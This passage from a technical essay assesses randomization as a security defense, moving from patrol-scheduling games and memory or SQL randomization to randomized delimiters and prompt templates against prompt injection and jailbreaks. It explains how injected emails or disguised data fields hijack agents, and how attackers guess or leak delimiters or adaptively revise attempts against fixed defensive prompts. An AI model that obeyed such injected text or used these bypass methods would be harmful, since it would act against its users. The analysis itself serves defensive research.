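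People also find real randomness suspicious. A Coast Guard user noticed that in 60 days PROTECT had scheduled no patrol to start at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m., and asked whether the program was broken. If each of 24 starting hours is equally likely, 60 draws should miss about two on average. An and colleagues eventually wrote a plain-language briefing on probability.

Simulations also showed a weakness in TRUSTS. Its early schedules set out a whole patrol in advance, but officers could rarely follow them because they often stop to write a citation and miss the next train. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues simulated riders who knew how often they would be checked. With no delays, 11.2% of them evaded the fare. With a 5% chance of delay at each step, evasion rose to 74.3% if officers gave up on an interrupted schedule and 43.9%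 if they improvised. Delays barely raised evasion under a new version, which gives officers a next move from wherever they are.

### Opinions, mock attackers and before-and-after counts

Experts who worked with the systems liked them. An assistant chief of the airport police told Congress that the airport had become safer, partly because of ARMOR. The Federal Air Marshal Service evaluated IRIS internally and then began a pilot, but didn't release the evaluation. According to *AI for Social Impact*, the airport police kept ARMOR for ten years, which is some evidence in its favor because an agency can drop a tool that gets in its way. But an officer can judge whether a schedule is convenient and looks sensible much more easily than whether it has deterred anyone.

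The Coast Guard also had a team play the part of terrorists and assess Boston's patrols before and after PROTECT. The team concluded that the patrols had become a better deterrent. An and colleagues give no figures for this, and the team was part of the Coast Guard and had helped to improve the patrols.

At the airport's checkpoints, police detected 4 drug-related offenses in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, which is more than nine times as many per month. But the number of checkpoints also varied over this period, and Jain and colleagues warn against drawing too many conclusions. ARMOR was designed to counter terrorists who study the checkpoints rather than drug offenders, most of whom probably haven't studied them.

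Boston's patrol records from before PROTECT show a busy day and a quiet day each week. Afterwards the quiet day disappeared, and crews visited the more valuable targets consistently. This is good evidence that the patrols became less predictable. Crews had documented no illicit activity before the change and reported some afterwards. But they had also received new guidance on how to patrol, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the schedule.

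The stories about PAWS are even harder to interpret. *Outsmarting poachers* (2019), an article from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), describes a test in Uganda in which PAWS sent rangers to a place they hadn't patrolled before. They found an elephant with its tusks cut off and, nearby, a roll of elephant snares. In other tests, rangers removed ten antelope snares before the snares caught anything. These finds suggest that PAWS predicts well where poachers go, but they aren't evidence about randomizing, because a fixed patrol sent to the same place would have found the same snares. In Malaysia, rangers refused to follow the routes PAWS suggested.

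### The fare inspection trial

The best evidence comes from a trial of TRUSTS on Los Angeles trains. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) calls TRUSTS the only one of these systems to have had a true field evaluation. Delle Fave and colleagues ran the trial on the Metro's Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Two officers followed the game's schedules on 11 days and schedules with equal probabilities on the other 10, without knowing which kind they were following.

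| Average per 30 minutes | Game's schedules | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings, citations and arrests | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Share of checked passengers caught | 16.0% | 15.7% |

The differences in the first two rows are large, and Delle Fave and colleagues found them statistically significant. The comparison may even understate them, because officers could ask for a new location if the assigned one seemed pointless. They did so on eight of the ten days with equal-probability schedules but never with the game's schedules, so their own judgment somewhat improved the weaker schedules.

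The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that officers caught about the same share of the people they checked under both schedules. The gain came because the game's schedules took officers to busier trains and stations, where they could check more people.

Both schedules in the trial were random, so it is good evidence for weighting a random schedule but almost no evidence for randomizing. Delle Fave and colleagues raise the possibility that officers who always went to the most crowded places would have caught as many people or more, but they had no time to test this. They expect a fixed schedule to fail eventually, as riders learn where the officers are, but 21 days of short patrols was too little time for riders to learn either schedule. They suggest a trial lasting about a year, and note that security agencies tend to resist long experiments.

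### Why deterrence is hard to measure

The trial was possible because fare evasion is common. Delle Fave and colleagues put potential evaders at 6% of 300,000 daily riders, or 18,000 people a day. Terrorist attacks are rare, and *AI for Social Impact* says that this made ARMOR especially hard to evaluate.

Suppose that, without patrols, terrorists would attack a certain airport once every 20 years on average, and that randomized patrols halve that rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is 78% with the patrols and 61% without them. Ten quiet years are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely with patrols that work as with patrols that do nothing.

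Counting lesser offenses avoids the shortage of data but makes the results ambiguous. Seizures should fall if patrols deter smugglers and rise if patrols catch more of them. Both the airport police and the Coast Guard took a rise as a good sign, but they could have read a fall the same way.

Alternating between old and new schedules, as in the Metro trial, wouldn't solve the problem for terrorism. Jain and colleagues considered doing this for six months to a year and decided against it. It raised ethical concerns, and the comparison would also require the number of travelers, the economy and world politics to stay the same. Attackers would also be watching a defense that kept switching, so they might behave differently than they would toward either schedule alone.

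Prompt defenses are much easier to test than patrols, because a researcher can run thousands of attacks on a copy of the assistant without hurting anyone. A claim that random delimiters stop attacks should therefore require stronger evidence than a claim about air marshals. Deterrence would still be as hard to measure in Dana's inbox as at the airport, because there is no count of the emails attackers decided not to send.

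### Attackers who choose badly or see little

Early security games assumed a perfect attacker, and the schedule that is optimal against that attacker can do badly against an imperfect one. In the two-target example, the best coverage leaves the attacker indifferent between the targets. An attacker who then chooses at random hits the major target half the time, and the defender's payoff drops from −1.67 to −3.17. If the guard instead spends three quarters of the time at the major target, the defender does slightly worse against a perfect attacker but gets about −2.08 against an imperfect one with λ = 1.

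An and colleagues found the same thing in simulations of Boston. Across the range of attackers they thought realistic, their schedule, designed for λ = 1.5, did better than one designed for a perfect attacker. When they added errors in carrying out the patrols, it did better against every attacker they tried. A schedule designed for a perfect attacker tends to leave several targets equally exposed, so missing a patrol at any of them makes that target the weakest point.

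Real attackers also learn from experience. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg security games* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) models attackers who respond to their own past successes and failures. Randomization can mislead such attackers. One who guesses Dana's delimiter by luck may conclude that the email was well written and keep sending it.

Jain and colleagues also mention laboratory tests of ARMOR's methods against human volunteers. The resulting schedules generally did very well, although the volunteers' choices had patterns that a different schedule might have exploited.

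Attackers may also have too few observations, which is a separate problem from poor judgment. To estimate a coverage probability of about one third to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, an attacker needs roughly 85 independent observations, or nearly three months of daily visits to the airport. Riders in the Metro trial had far less information. The schedules could still offer a guarantee because Delle Fave and colleagues had modeled fare evasion as a zero-sum game, where, as explained earlier, the best strategy doesn't depend on whether the opponent is watching.

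### Do the same conditions hold for prompts?

Jain and colleagues list four features that suit a problem to their approach: intelligent opponents, strategies that opponents can observe, targets of different value, and too few resources to protect everything. They cite computer networks as a similar setting. Prompt randomization shares the first two features. But the gains in the Metro trial, and most of those in the simulations, came from sending guards where they were most useful, and no delimiter in an interchangeable list is more useful than another. Choosing each with equal probability is already optimal, so randomizing them can't provide the best-documented benefit of randomized patrols.

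Whatever remains has to come from unpredictability, which helps patrols for reasons that only partly apply to prompts.

| Condition | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Guards are scarce | Only for templates with different weaknesses | Only for templates with different weaknesses |
| Attempts are costly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Failure can lead to capture | Sometimes, through the user's account | Seldom |
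| The attacker sees little | Only if each call gets a new draw | Mostly |
| No one attack works on every target | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Airport police randomize patrols because they don't have enough dogs to cover every terminal at once. An application can easily put delimiters around every email, so it doesn't need to ration them. Prompt templates are a closer match to patrols because an application uses only one per request. If each template resists attacks that the others let through, any choice leaves the application open to some attacks, and randomizing can hide which ones. There is no reason to randomize if one template is best against every attack. Human review of an assistant's actions would fit the patrol model better than delimiters or templates, because reviewers can't check everything. Sinha and colleagues describe "audit games" of this kind, which researchers have applied to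 privacy audits in US hospitals.

Someone planning to attack an airport may need months to prepare and probably gets only one chance. Security games reflect this by having the attacker choose a single target. Prompt injections take much less effort. Even an attacker who has to wait for Dana to ask for a summary of her email can send several versions at once. A provider can limit how many requests a user makes, but Dana's assistant can't limit how many strangers write to her without also losing some of her real mail.

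**Capture after failure.** A guard in a security game punishes the attacker as well as stopping the attack. In the example, an attacker who runs into the guard gets −4 or −5, and these penalties lower the expected payoff to 0, which makes staying home just as good as attacking. If the guard only turned the attacker away, for a payoff of 0, the best coverage of the major target would be five sixths, and the attacker would expect 1.67 from either target. The defender could still steer the attacker toward the minor target, but no schedule could make staying home the better choice.

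Failed prompt injections usually resemble this second case. A direct attacker has an account that the provider can close, and perhaps a payment card that identifies them. But the sender of a malicious email can use a throwaway address, and if the attack fails, Dana's summary may look normal. Logging failed attempts gives the defender a chance to respond, but few senders of malicious email face anything comparable to the immediate fine a fare evader pays when caught by an inspector.

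**Limited surveillance.** An attacker may need three months to learn the probabilities at an airport, but can learn an application's probabilities in minutes if its code is public. The zero-sum guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the probabilities, as long as today's draw stays hidden. Prompts have an advantage here because a patrol can't fully hide its draw. A driver may see a checkpoint from down the road and turn around. Sinha and colleagues describe a separate class of "patrolling games" for attackers who can act while a patrol is under way.

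Unlike someone who can look down a road for a patrol, an indirect attacker can't see the random delimiters before attacking, because the application draws them after the attacker has written the email. A direct attacker can learn them in advance only if the application reuses them, since the model may repeat them in a reply.

Security games assume that a guard could cover any target, as at an airport, where a guard might be wherever the attacker strikes. An injected text that takes over the assistant whatever the delimiters or template would break this assumption, because it is like a target that no guard can reach. If the two-target example had a third target of this kind, worth 2 to the attacker, the attacker would strike there whenever the guard covered the other two well, and a better patrol schedule wouldn't help.

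This condition seems the most likely to fail for both kinds of injection. A direct attacker can use trial and error on the live system to look for a text that works against every draw. An indirect attacker can do the same with a personal account. The draws there will differ from Dana's, but this doesn't matter if the text works against all of them.

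## Moving target defense in computer security and its first uses on language models

In 1997, Stephanie Forrest, Anil Somayaji and David Ackley proposed that software should vary at random from one computer to the next, so that an attack on one copy wouldn't work on all of them. The protection a moving target defense gives depends on what changes, how often, and how many values it can take. In Dana's assistant, the delimiters around an email might change with every request and take one of 84 values.

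### Address-space randomization

A program keeps its instructions and data in memory, at locations numbered by addresses. In a buffer overflow attack, the attacker sends more input than the program has room for. The excess overwrites nearby memory, which may include the address of the code that the program will run next. An attacker who knows the address of useful code can then make the program run it. Address-space randomization loads parts of the program at a random position each time it starts, so the attacker has to guess the address.

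*On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) tested PaX, which randomizes memory addresses on Linux. On the 32-bit processors of the time, PaX could vary only 16 bits of the address of the area containing shared libraries, which allowed 65,536 possible positions. The lowest 12 bits had to stay fixed because the system manages memory in whole pages, and varying the top four would have left too little room for large blocks of data. PaX also moved the area as a single block, so one correct guess gave the attacker the address of every function in it.

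Existing attacks of this type also had to guess a second random position, for a total of 40 bits if the attacker guessed both at once. Shacham and colleagues found an attack that had to guess only the 16-bit position. The strength of the defense therefore depends on the entropy of what the best attack has to guess, which can be much less than the total the defender has added.

They tried the attack on an Apache web server to which they had added a flaw modeled on a real one. Each wrong guess crashed one of the server's worker processes, and the server started a replacement with the same memory layout. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810 seconds.

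More entropy would have made the attack much slower. Shacham and colleagues thought that 32-bit systems could reach 20 bits at most, which would have lengthened the average attack to about an hour. But they expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available. At the same speed, guessing 40 bits would take about 115 years on average.

The developers of PaX suggested adding a program to monitor crashes. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would work, because an administrator can't diagnose an attack in 216 seconds, and a monitor that shuts the server down lets anyone take the site offline by guessing wrong. If the monitor reacts only to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can safely make nine guesses a minute and find a 16-bit secret in about two and a half days on average.

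### What redrawing the secret adds

PaX chose a layout when the program started and kept it until the program ended. Shacham and colleagues showed that choosing a new layout after every guess at most doubles the expected number of guesses an attacker needs.

Suppose there are N equally likely values. If the secret stays fixed, the attacker can try each value once and never repeat a failed guess. The chance that guess number t is the first to succeed is

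(N − 1)/N × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × … × (N − t + 1)/(N − t + 2) × 1/(N − t + 1) = 1/N,

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The right value is thus equally likely to turn up at any point in the attacker's list, and the expected number of guesses is

(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2.

If the defender draws a new value before every guess, past failures rule nothing out, and each guess succeeds with probability 1/N. Let E be the expected number of guesses. The attacker makes one guess and, with probability 1 − 1/N, is back at the start, so

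E = 1 + (1 − 1/N)E, which gives E = N.

The ratio of the two results is 2N/(N + 1), which is always less than 2, so redrawing is worth at most one extra bit of entropy. For PaX, it would raise the expected number of guesses from about 32,768 to 65,536, which would take another 216 seconds at the same speed.

These averages don't show the difference in the worst case. An attacker is certain to find a fixed secret within N guesses, but has about a 37% chance of not finding a redrawn one in N guesses. For an attacker who makes only a few guesses, the two are almost equally hard to find.

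Leaks are a much better reason to redraw. An attacker who learned one library address in a program protected by PaX could calculate all the others without guessing, and they stayed correct for as long as the program ran. If the defender draws independently for each request, an old value doesn't help the attacker predict the next one, so the expected number of guesses is still N. Redrawing fails only if the attacker can use the leaked value before the next draw.

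A defender may have to choose between adding entropy and randomizing more often. Shacham and colleagues estimated that shuffling the functions within a library when it is built would add 10 to 12 bits of entropy. But rebuilding a system's standard libraries takes so long that administrators would rarely do it, and because programs share these libraries, any user of the machine could look up the new positions.

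### Instruction sets and SQL keywords

Address-space randomization hides the location of code, while instruction-set randomization gives each running program its own random encoding of the processor's instructions. If an attacker injects code without knowing the encoding, the code turns into invalid instructions and the program stops with an error. In *Randomized Instruction Sets and Runtime Environments*, Keromytis describes the random choice as a key and the aim as separating code from data, which is also the aim of delimiters in a prompt.

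The key protects only against attackers who inject their own code. Shacham and colleagues point out that their attack runs functions already in the program, which have the right encoding. So instruction-set randomization doesn't stop it, however long the key is.

Boyd, Kc and colleagues note that attackers also inject commands in languages such as SQL and Perl. In *SQLrand*, Boyd and Keromytis applied the same idea to SQL, the language applications use to send commands to databases. Their system is the closest parallel to a randomized prompt because it puts a secret into the command language.

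Suppose the bakery's website lets customers look up orders by name. The developer writes the SQL command in advance, with a gap for the name, and uses a tool that appends a random number to every SQL keyword. If the number is 123, "select" becomes "select123". The website fills the gap with whatever the customer types and sends the command to a proxy, a program between the website and the database. The proxy recognizes a keyword only if it ends in the right number. It removes the numbers and passes an ordinary SQL command to the database.

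If someone types SQL into the name field, the SQL keywords lack the number, so the proxy treats them as ordinary words. The command is then no longer valid SQL, and the proxy rejects it. To get a command through, the attacker has to guess the number, which serves as the key. Boyd and Keromytis used 32-character keys in their performance tests. If all the characters are digits, there are 10³² possible keys, equivalent to about 106 bits. The proxy added at most 6.5 milliseconds to a query, and it blocked the injections they tried on a page of their own and on two existing applications.

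One of these applications, the bulletin board phpBB, also leaked the key. By default it showed users the SQL command whenever a search found nothing, including when the command was rejected. An attacker could therefore read the key after a failed attack and use it in the next one. Boyd and Keromytis had prevented leaks through the database's error messages by having the proxy remove the numbers first, but the application could still print its own copy of the command. The key was part of the developer's code, so it would have kept working until someone replaced it.

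Later work made the technique easier to adopt. Locasto and Keromytis, in *PachyRand*, built it into the software that connects Java programs to a PostgreSQL database. Willenson (2012), in *Preventing injection attacks through automated randomization of keywords*, developed a system that changes the keywords automatically while the application runs.

### When moving is expensive

Some systems have only a few possible configurations, and switching between them takes work. In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) studied a web application that could run in PHP or Python, with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database. A random choice among these four configurations provides at most two bits of entropy. An attacker could easily guess which one is running, so the application's security depends on known attacks failing against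 some of them.

They modeled the choice as a leader–follower game with three types of attacker, each with different skills. Each type knows the probability of each configuration and picks the attack with the highest expected payoff. The attacks and payoffs came from a public database of software vulnerabilities. If an attack works on the current configuration, the defender loses that attack's impact score. Otherwise, the defender loses nothing.

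Switching has its own cost. Let xᵢ be the probability of configuration i, and K(i, j) the cost of moving from i to j, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the application draws independently each time, the defender wants to maximize

expected security payoff − α × (the sum of K(i, j)·xᵢ·xⱼ over all i and j),

where α is the importance of switching costs relative to security. The system's administrators put the cost of changing only the language at 2. Changing the database cost between 5 and 10, because the application has to convert and copy the data.

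The best strategy used only the two PostgreSQL configurations, each half of the time, because the most powerful attacks targeted the MySQL configurations. Sengupta and colleagues compared it with choosing all four configurations equally often, which was then the usual method. The switching costs below are derived from their cost table. The last column is for a second test, in which they raised the cost of switching between the two PostgreSQL configurations from 2 to 10.

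| Strategy | Security payoff | Average switching cost | Average cost in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally often | −5 | 4.25 | 5.25 |
| PostgreSQL configurations only | −3.25 | 1 | 5 |

In the second test, their solver recommended using all four equally often when α was between 0.4 and 1.2, even though the PostgreSQL mixture is still better on both security and cost. This is probably because the solver only estimates the products xᵢ·xⱼ.

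The optimized strategy also did better when the defender misjudged who was attacking. When Sengupta and colleagues varied the probability of each type of attacker, the optimized strategy fell short of the best possible payoff by about 6% on average, compared with 88% for the uniform strategy. They also found that, with α at 0.2, fixing the single most important vulnerability improved the defender's overall score to −2.44, and fixing the best pair improved it to −1.97.

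These results show that uniform switching can be a poor choice, as the fair coin was for the two templates. They are weaker evidence that switching is better than not switching, because the comparison leaves out the best single configuration, which has no switching cost. The model also assumes that attackers can't see which configuration is running, and this is hard to ensure for a web server.

Power grid operators face a similar trade-off when they change network settings to expose false measurements. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) labels each possible change with its effect on detection and operating cost, and trains a model to propose varied changes that do well on both. Randomizing a prompt mostly avoids this trade-off, because the random assembly that Wang and colleagues tested adds almost no delay. Switching between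 language models is more like switching databases, because models differ in price and answer quality.

### The first tests on language models

The earliest tests were of defenses against jailbreaks rather than injected emails. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) sent each request to eight chatbots, including ChatGPT and several versions of Llama 2. A filter scored the answers for toxicity and usefulness, and the system picked at random from those that passed. They tested four fixed attack prompts, and the most effective one worked on three of the eight chatbots. With the defense, none of the four worked, and the system stopped refusing to answer.

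This seems to be due to the filter. Across the four prompts, 5 of the 32 original answers were harmful, so picking a chatbot at random without a filter would have let through about 16% of attacks. Once the filter has removed every harmful answer, always picking the first remaining answer is just as safe as picking at random. The prompts were written in advance, and no attacker tried to get a harmful answer past the filter.

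In *FlexLLM*, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) instead varied the settings that control how a single model chooses its next token. Besides temperature, they changed top-k, which limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p, which limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With a limit on answer length, their lists of values allow 3,990 combinations. They tested the combinations against known jailbreaks, gave each a probability based on the results, and drew one for every request. They also varied the system prompt, using rewordings that had resisted jailbreaks in the same kind of test.

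They compared this with keeping one group of settings and with drawing the settings at random without the weighting. The next table shows the success rates for each approach, averaged over four published jailbreak methods.

| Model | Fixed settings | Random settings | Full defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin-Llama2-7B | 50.5% | 49% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.5% | 13% | 2.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
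| Guanaco-7B | 5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Random settings did about as well as fixed ones on every model except Falcon. Most of the improvement must therefore come from choosing good settings, from the reworded system prompts, or from both, but the experiment can't separate these. It also doesn't test whether the best settings and prompt would do equally well if they never changed. The published algorithm adds to the uncertainty because it lowers the probability of settings that produce refusals, even though a refusal is the right response to a jailbreak.

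The attacker in *FlexLLM* has no access to the target and prepares the attack on a different model. Chen and colleagues ran one test that they describe as adaptive, in which the attacker tells the model to avoid the apology that the defense uses to recognize a refusal. Two attack methods scored 0% in this test, but they also scored 0% against the same model, Llama2-7B-chat, with no defense. The test therefore can't show whether the defense stops adaptive attackers.

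### Changing the defenses of agents

Work from 2025 and 2026 deals more often with agents, which can act on what they read. Some of the defenses change parts of the system that an injected instruction doesn't depend on. ADA, a 2025 system cited in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), is a moving target defense that keeps replacing the infrastructure that AI software runs on. This could remove an intruder who has taken over a server, but a malicious email reaches Dana's assistant as the same text whichever server handles her request.

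Other defenses change in response to attacks instead of at random. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a library of detectors for known injections with a second component that writes and checks new detectors. On a benchmark of new injection techniques, the library alone remained vulnerable, as did other fixed defenses. Adding the second component substantially lowered the attack success rate in three agent environments. This is good evidence that defenses need updating, but the benefit comes from better detectors rather than from unpredictability.

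A fixed prompt defense can also fail against an attacker who hasn't read it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested fixed defensive prompts against an attacker who didn't know their wording but used a language model to revise failed attempts. The attacker got past the defense within a few queries on the more vulnerable models, though not on Claude Sonnet 5. If attackers don't need to know the wording, hiding it through random changes may offer little protection. The changes could still slow attackers down, because they would be revising their attempts based on responses from a defense that has since changed.

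The same experiments show that a target can move without anyone planning it. The attack worked on GPT-4.1-mini at first but had stopped working when the researchers tested it again. They couldn't tell whether a change to the model by the provider or something else was the cause. Anyone comparing a random defense with a fixed one should therefore alternate between them over the same period, because otherwise a change in the model could look like an effect of the defense.

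### What happens to text without the secret

The most important difference between SQLrand and a randomized prompt is that a language model may still obey a command that lacks the secret. SQLrand's proxy rejects an SQL keyword without the right number, and a processor can't run an instruction in the wrong encoding. A language model may give less weight to text outside the valid markers, but no such rule stops it from obeying that text.

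*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured how loosely models treat structure. In these attacks, the injected text is disguised as part of the trusted data that an agent works with, such as a field in a record or a button on a web page. Even with delimiters that any parser would reject, the attacks succeeded 35.8% to 43.3% of the time on records in JSON, a common data format, and 20% to 53.3% of the time on web pages.

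The researchers then added a random string to the names of the fields, and compared attackers who guessed it correctly with those who didn't.

| Attack success rate | JSON records | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Random string, missing or wrong guess | 0–3% | 0% |
| Random string, correct guess | 0–3% | 60–100% |

On web pages, the defense works only while the attacker doesn't know the string. On JSON records, attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time without the defense, and adding the string lowered that rate a great deal. It lowered the rate just as much when the attacker knew the string, so unpredictability can't be the reason. A test with a fixed string in the same place would show whether the change in format is enough to lower the rate.

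These attacks are also a favorable case for randomization, because they rely on imitating a structure that the defender can change. An email that asks Dana's assistant to do something doesn't have to imitate anything. It is closer to the attack on PaX that reused the program's own functions, because the assistant can already send mail and the attacker only has to get it to do so.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares prompt injection defenses to data execution prevention, a feature that marks areas of memory as data and stops the computer from running anything stored there. The defenses are meant to do the same for text but don't provide a robust boundary. The paper recommends recording where text came from and having software outside the model check each tool call.

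*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* provides some evidence for moving the check outside the model. Its automated attacker learned from each response and made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defense that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Filtering is easier there than in Dana's inbox, because the developer knows exactly which secrets must not appear in an answer. The application can't use a list of forbidden strings to determine whether Dana wanted an email sent to the warehouse.

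## Random delimiters and random prompt templates

Learn Prompting's *Random Sequence Enclosure* credits the idea of enclosing untrusted text in random strings to a 2022 post by Stuart Armstrong and R. Gorman, so the idea is about as old as the term "prompt injection".

Later versions differ in how they choose the string and, more importantly, in what checks it. In most, only the model checks it, but in a few, ordinary software also looks for an exact match, as SQLrand's proxy did.

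### Polymorphic Prompt Assembling

To build their list of delimiters, Wang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs by hand, ranging from single brackets to long rows of symbols, and tested them against variants of their 20 strongest attacks. They discarded every pair that let through more than 20% of the attacks and kept 20 of the others. A language model then wrote variations on those 20, and the researchers repeated the test over several rounds, keeping the best each time. The final list had 84 pairs, each of which let through at most 10% of the attacks, with an average of at most 5%.

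The best delimiter pairs were at least ten characters long, used ordinary keyboard symbols, and contained words such as BEGIN and END. Emoji pairs never reduced the attack success rate below 10%, perhaps because the model processed them as decoration.

For each request, the application picks one of these delimiter pairs uniformly at random and writes it into a randomly chosen template, so that the instructions name the exact boundary. Otherwise the model couldn't tell the real boundary from an imitation inside the email. But naming the boundary also puts a second copy of the secret in the prompt, next to the instructions that attackers most often try to extract.

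### What a longer list can do

Suppose an attacker knows all n pairs on the list and includes a guess in the attack. The guess is right with probability 1/n, and Wang and colleagues assume that a right guess always succeeds. After a wrong guess, the attack still succeeds with some probability p, averaged over the delimiters on the list. The per-attempt success probability is therefore

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n)·p.

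They work out two cases. With 100 pairs and p = 5%, P is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.95%. With 1,000 pairs and p = 1%, it is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01, or 1.099%. The second case changes both numbers at once, so it helps to separate them:

| Pairs on the list | p = 5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 6.13% | 2.18% |
| 100 | 5.95% | 1.99% |
| 1,000 | 5.10% | 1.10% |
| No limit | 5% | 1% |

Making the list ten times longer lowers P from 5.95% by less than one percentage point, while reducing p from 5% to 1% lowers it by almost four. As the list grows, the 1/n term approaches zero and P approaches p, so a longer list cannot reduce the risk below p.

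The formula overstates the danger of a right guess. In *I Tested Delimiter-Based Prompt Injection Defense Across 13 LLMs*, a blog post by the pseudonymous developer Whetlan, only about 11% of attacks that contained the real delimiters succeeded, compared with about 14% of crude attacks that ignored them. The post covers only one summarization task, but it is a rare direct comparison, and knowing the delimiters hardly helped attackers in that test.

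The formula probably uses too low a value for p. The value depends on the attacks as well as the delimiters, and Wang and colleagues estimated it with attacks they already had. A better attack would raise p, however long the list is.

They also give a formula for an attacker who doesn't know the list, ((n − 1)/n)·p, which drops the 1/n term. This can't be quite right, because it would make an application with a single secret delimiter (n = 1) impossible to attack. If the attacker never guesses correctly, every attempt is a wrong guess, so the probability is p.

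### What the 2025 tests measured

In their main test, Wang and colleagues ran their 1,200 samples of 12 known attack types five times each on four models, for 6,000 attempts per model. All four models are now well behind the best ones. The assistant's task was to summarize a text, and another language model judged whether the assistant had followed the injected instruction instead.

| Model | Success rate over all samples | Success rate of the best attack type |
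|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.83% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.92% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.28% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.17% | 33.4% |

The paper emphasizes the middle column, but the last column is closer to the leader–follower game, where the attacker picks the most effective attack available. On Llama, the best attack type was role playing, which was four times as effective as the average.

Even the attacks in the last column were not optimized against this defense. The delimiters also had an advantage because the researchers had selected them using attacks from the same collection. Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

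None of their tables compares a random draw with a fixed delimiter of equal quality. If an attack is written in advance and its text doesn't depend on the delimiter, its success rate against a random draw is the average of its success rates against each delimiter on the list. Always using the best single delimiter would therefore do at least as well. The low success rates in the table are evidence that the delimiters and instructions are good, but they don't support drawing them at random.

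A second experiment suggests that the instructions matter most. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five different instructions, all with the same list of random delimiters, and attacked each version more than 300 times. The best instruction stated where the user's input began and ended, and told the model to ignore any instructions inside. Attacks on this version succeeded 21.24% of the time. The worst instruction called the same space a valid input zone and warned in capitals about external commands, and 94.55% of attacks on it succeeded. Success rates for the other three were between 25% and 46%.

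The delimiters were equally unpredictable in the worst and best versions. The experiment also shows that choosing templates at random can weaken a defense. An application that picked one of the five at random would have let through about 47% of these attacks, compared with 21% if it always used the best one. This is the same mistake as flipping a fair coin in the game with two templates. The main test used the best style of instruction, so its results aren't evidence for varying the style.

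With the same style and model, attacks succeeded 21.24% of the time in the wording experiment and 1.83% of the time in the main test. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The wording experiment may have used harder attacks, or the main test may have used better delimiters. Either way, the defense does not always keep the attack success rate near 2%.

Wang and colleagues also compared their defense with commercial detectors on the PINT benchmark, where it came second with 97.68% accuracy. Dorzhiev and Liu chose not to run PINT on their own version. PINT scores programs on whether they correctly label a text as an attack, and a defense that only rearranges the prompt doesn't label anything.

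### A fresh delimiter for each request

The strings that Dorzhiev and Liu generate for each request contain 24 hexadecimal digits, which gives 96 bits. The chance of guessing one is about 1 in 8 × 10²⁸, so the first term of the formula is effectively zero and P equals p.

They tested two attack texts that other researchers had published after the original defense. M1 combines disguised spelling with a sense of urgency, and M2 is meant to change how the model interprets its situation. Each figure below comes from 100 runs of a single text.

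| Attack text and model | List of 84 pairs | Fresh delimiters |
|---|---|---|
| M1 on Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 38% |
| M1 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% |
| M2 on Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 0% |

In the 2025 test, a Llama model of the same version and size, defended by the same list, let through 8.17% of attacks. One new text, which its creators hadn't designed to beat this defense, succeeded 88% of the time, about ten times as often as the old collection.

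The drop from 88% to 38% is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (80–93% and 29–48%) don't overlap. On DeepSeek the intervals do overlap, and chance alone would often produce a gap of about seven points. All these intervals measure variation between repeated runs with one text, so they don't indicate how other attacks would do.

Unpredictability is unlikely to have caused the drop on Llama. The attack text was the same every time, so no attacker was using knowledge of the list. No delimiter leaked in any of these runs, so nobody could have reused one. The model also handles each request separately, so it has no information about whether a delimiter is new or was already in use the day before.

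The most likely cause is the format of the strings. The fresh delimiters are all 36 or 38 characters long and have the word BEGIN or END near the start, and length and labels were among the features that had worked best in 2025. The old list was tuned on GPT-3.5 and may include pairs that Llama tends to ignore. Generating one of the new strings and using it for all 100 requests could settle this. If M1 still succeeded about 38% of the time, the format would be responsible, and the same protection would be available without any randomness.

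Dorzhiev and Liu suggest instead that fresh delimiters help more on models that are more vulnerable to begin with. The two models they tested fit that pattern but are too few to establish a trend. On both models, an attacker with no chance of guessing the secret still succeeded 38% of the time.

They also ran 14 other texts, 30 times each in each mode. One of these was harmless. Six texts had some success against the old list, and all six did worse against fresh delimiters. The paper gives the margin of error at N = 30 as ±9 percentage points for a success rate of 50%. By its own formula, the 95% margin for an observed rate r is

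1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/N + 1.96²/(4N²)) ÷ (1 + 1.96²/N).

With r = 0.5 and N = 30, this is 1.96 × 0.097 ÷ 1.128, or about 0.17, so the true margin is ±17 points. The stated figure matches one standard error, √(0.25/30) = 0.091, which gives about 68% confidence instead of 95%.

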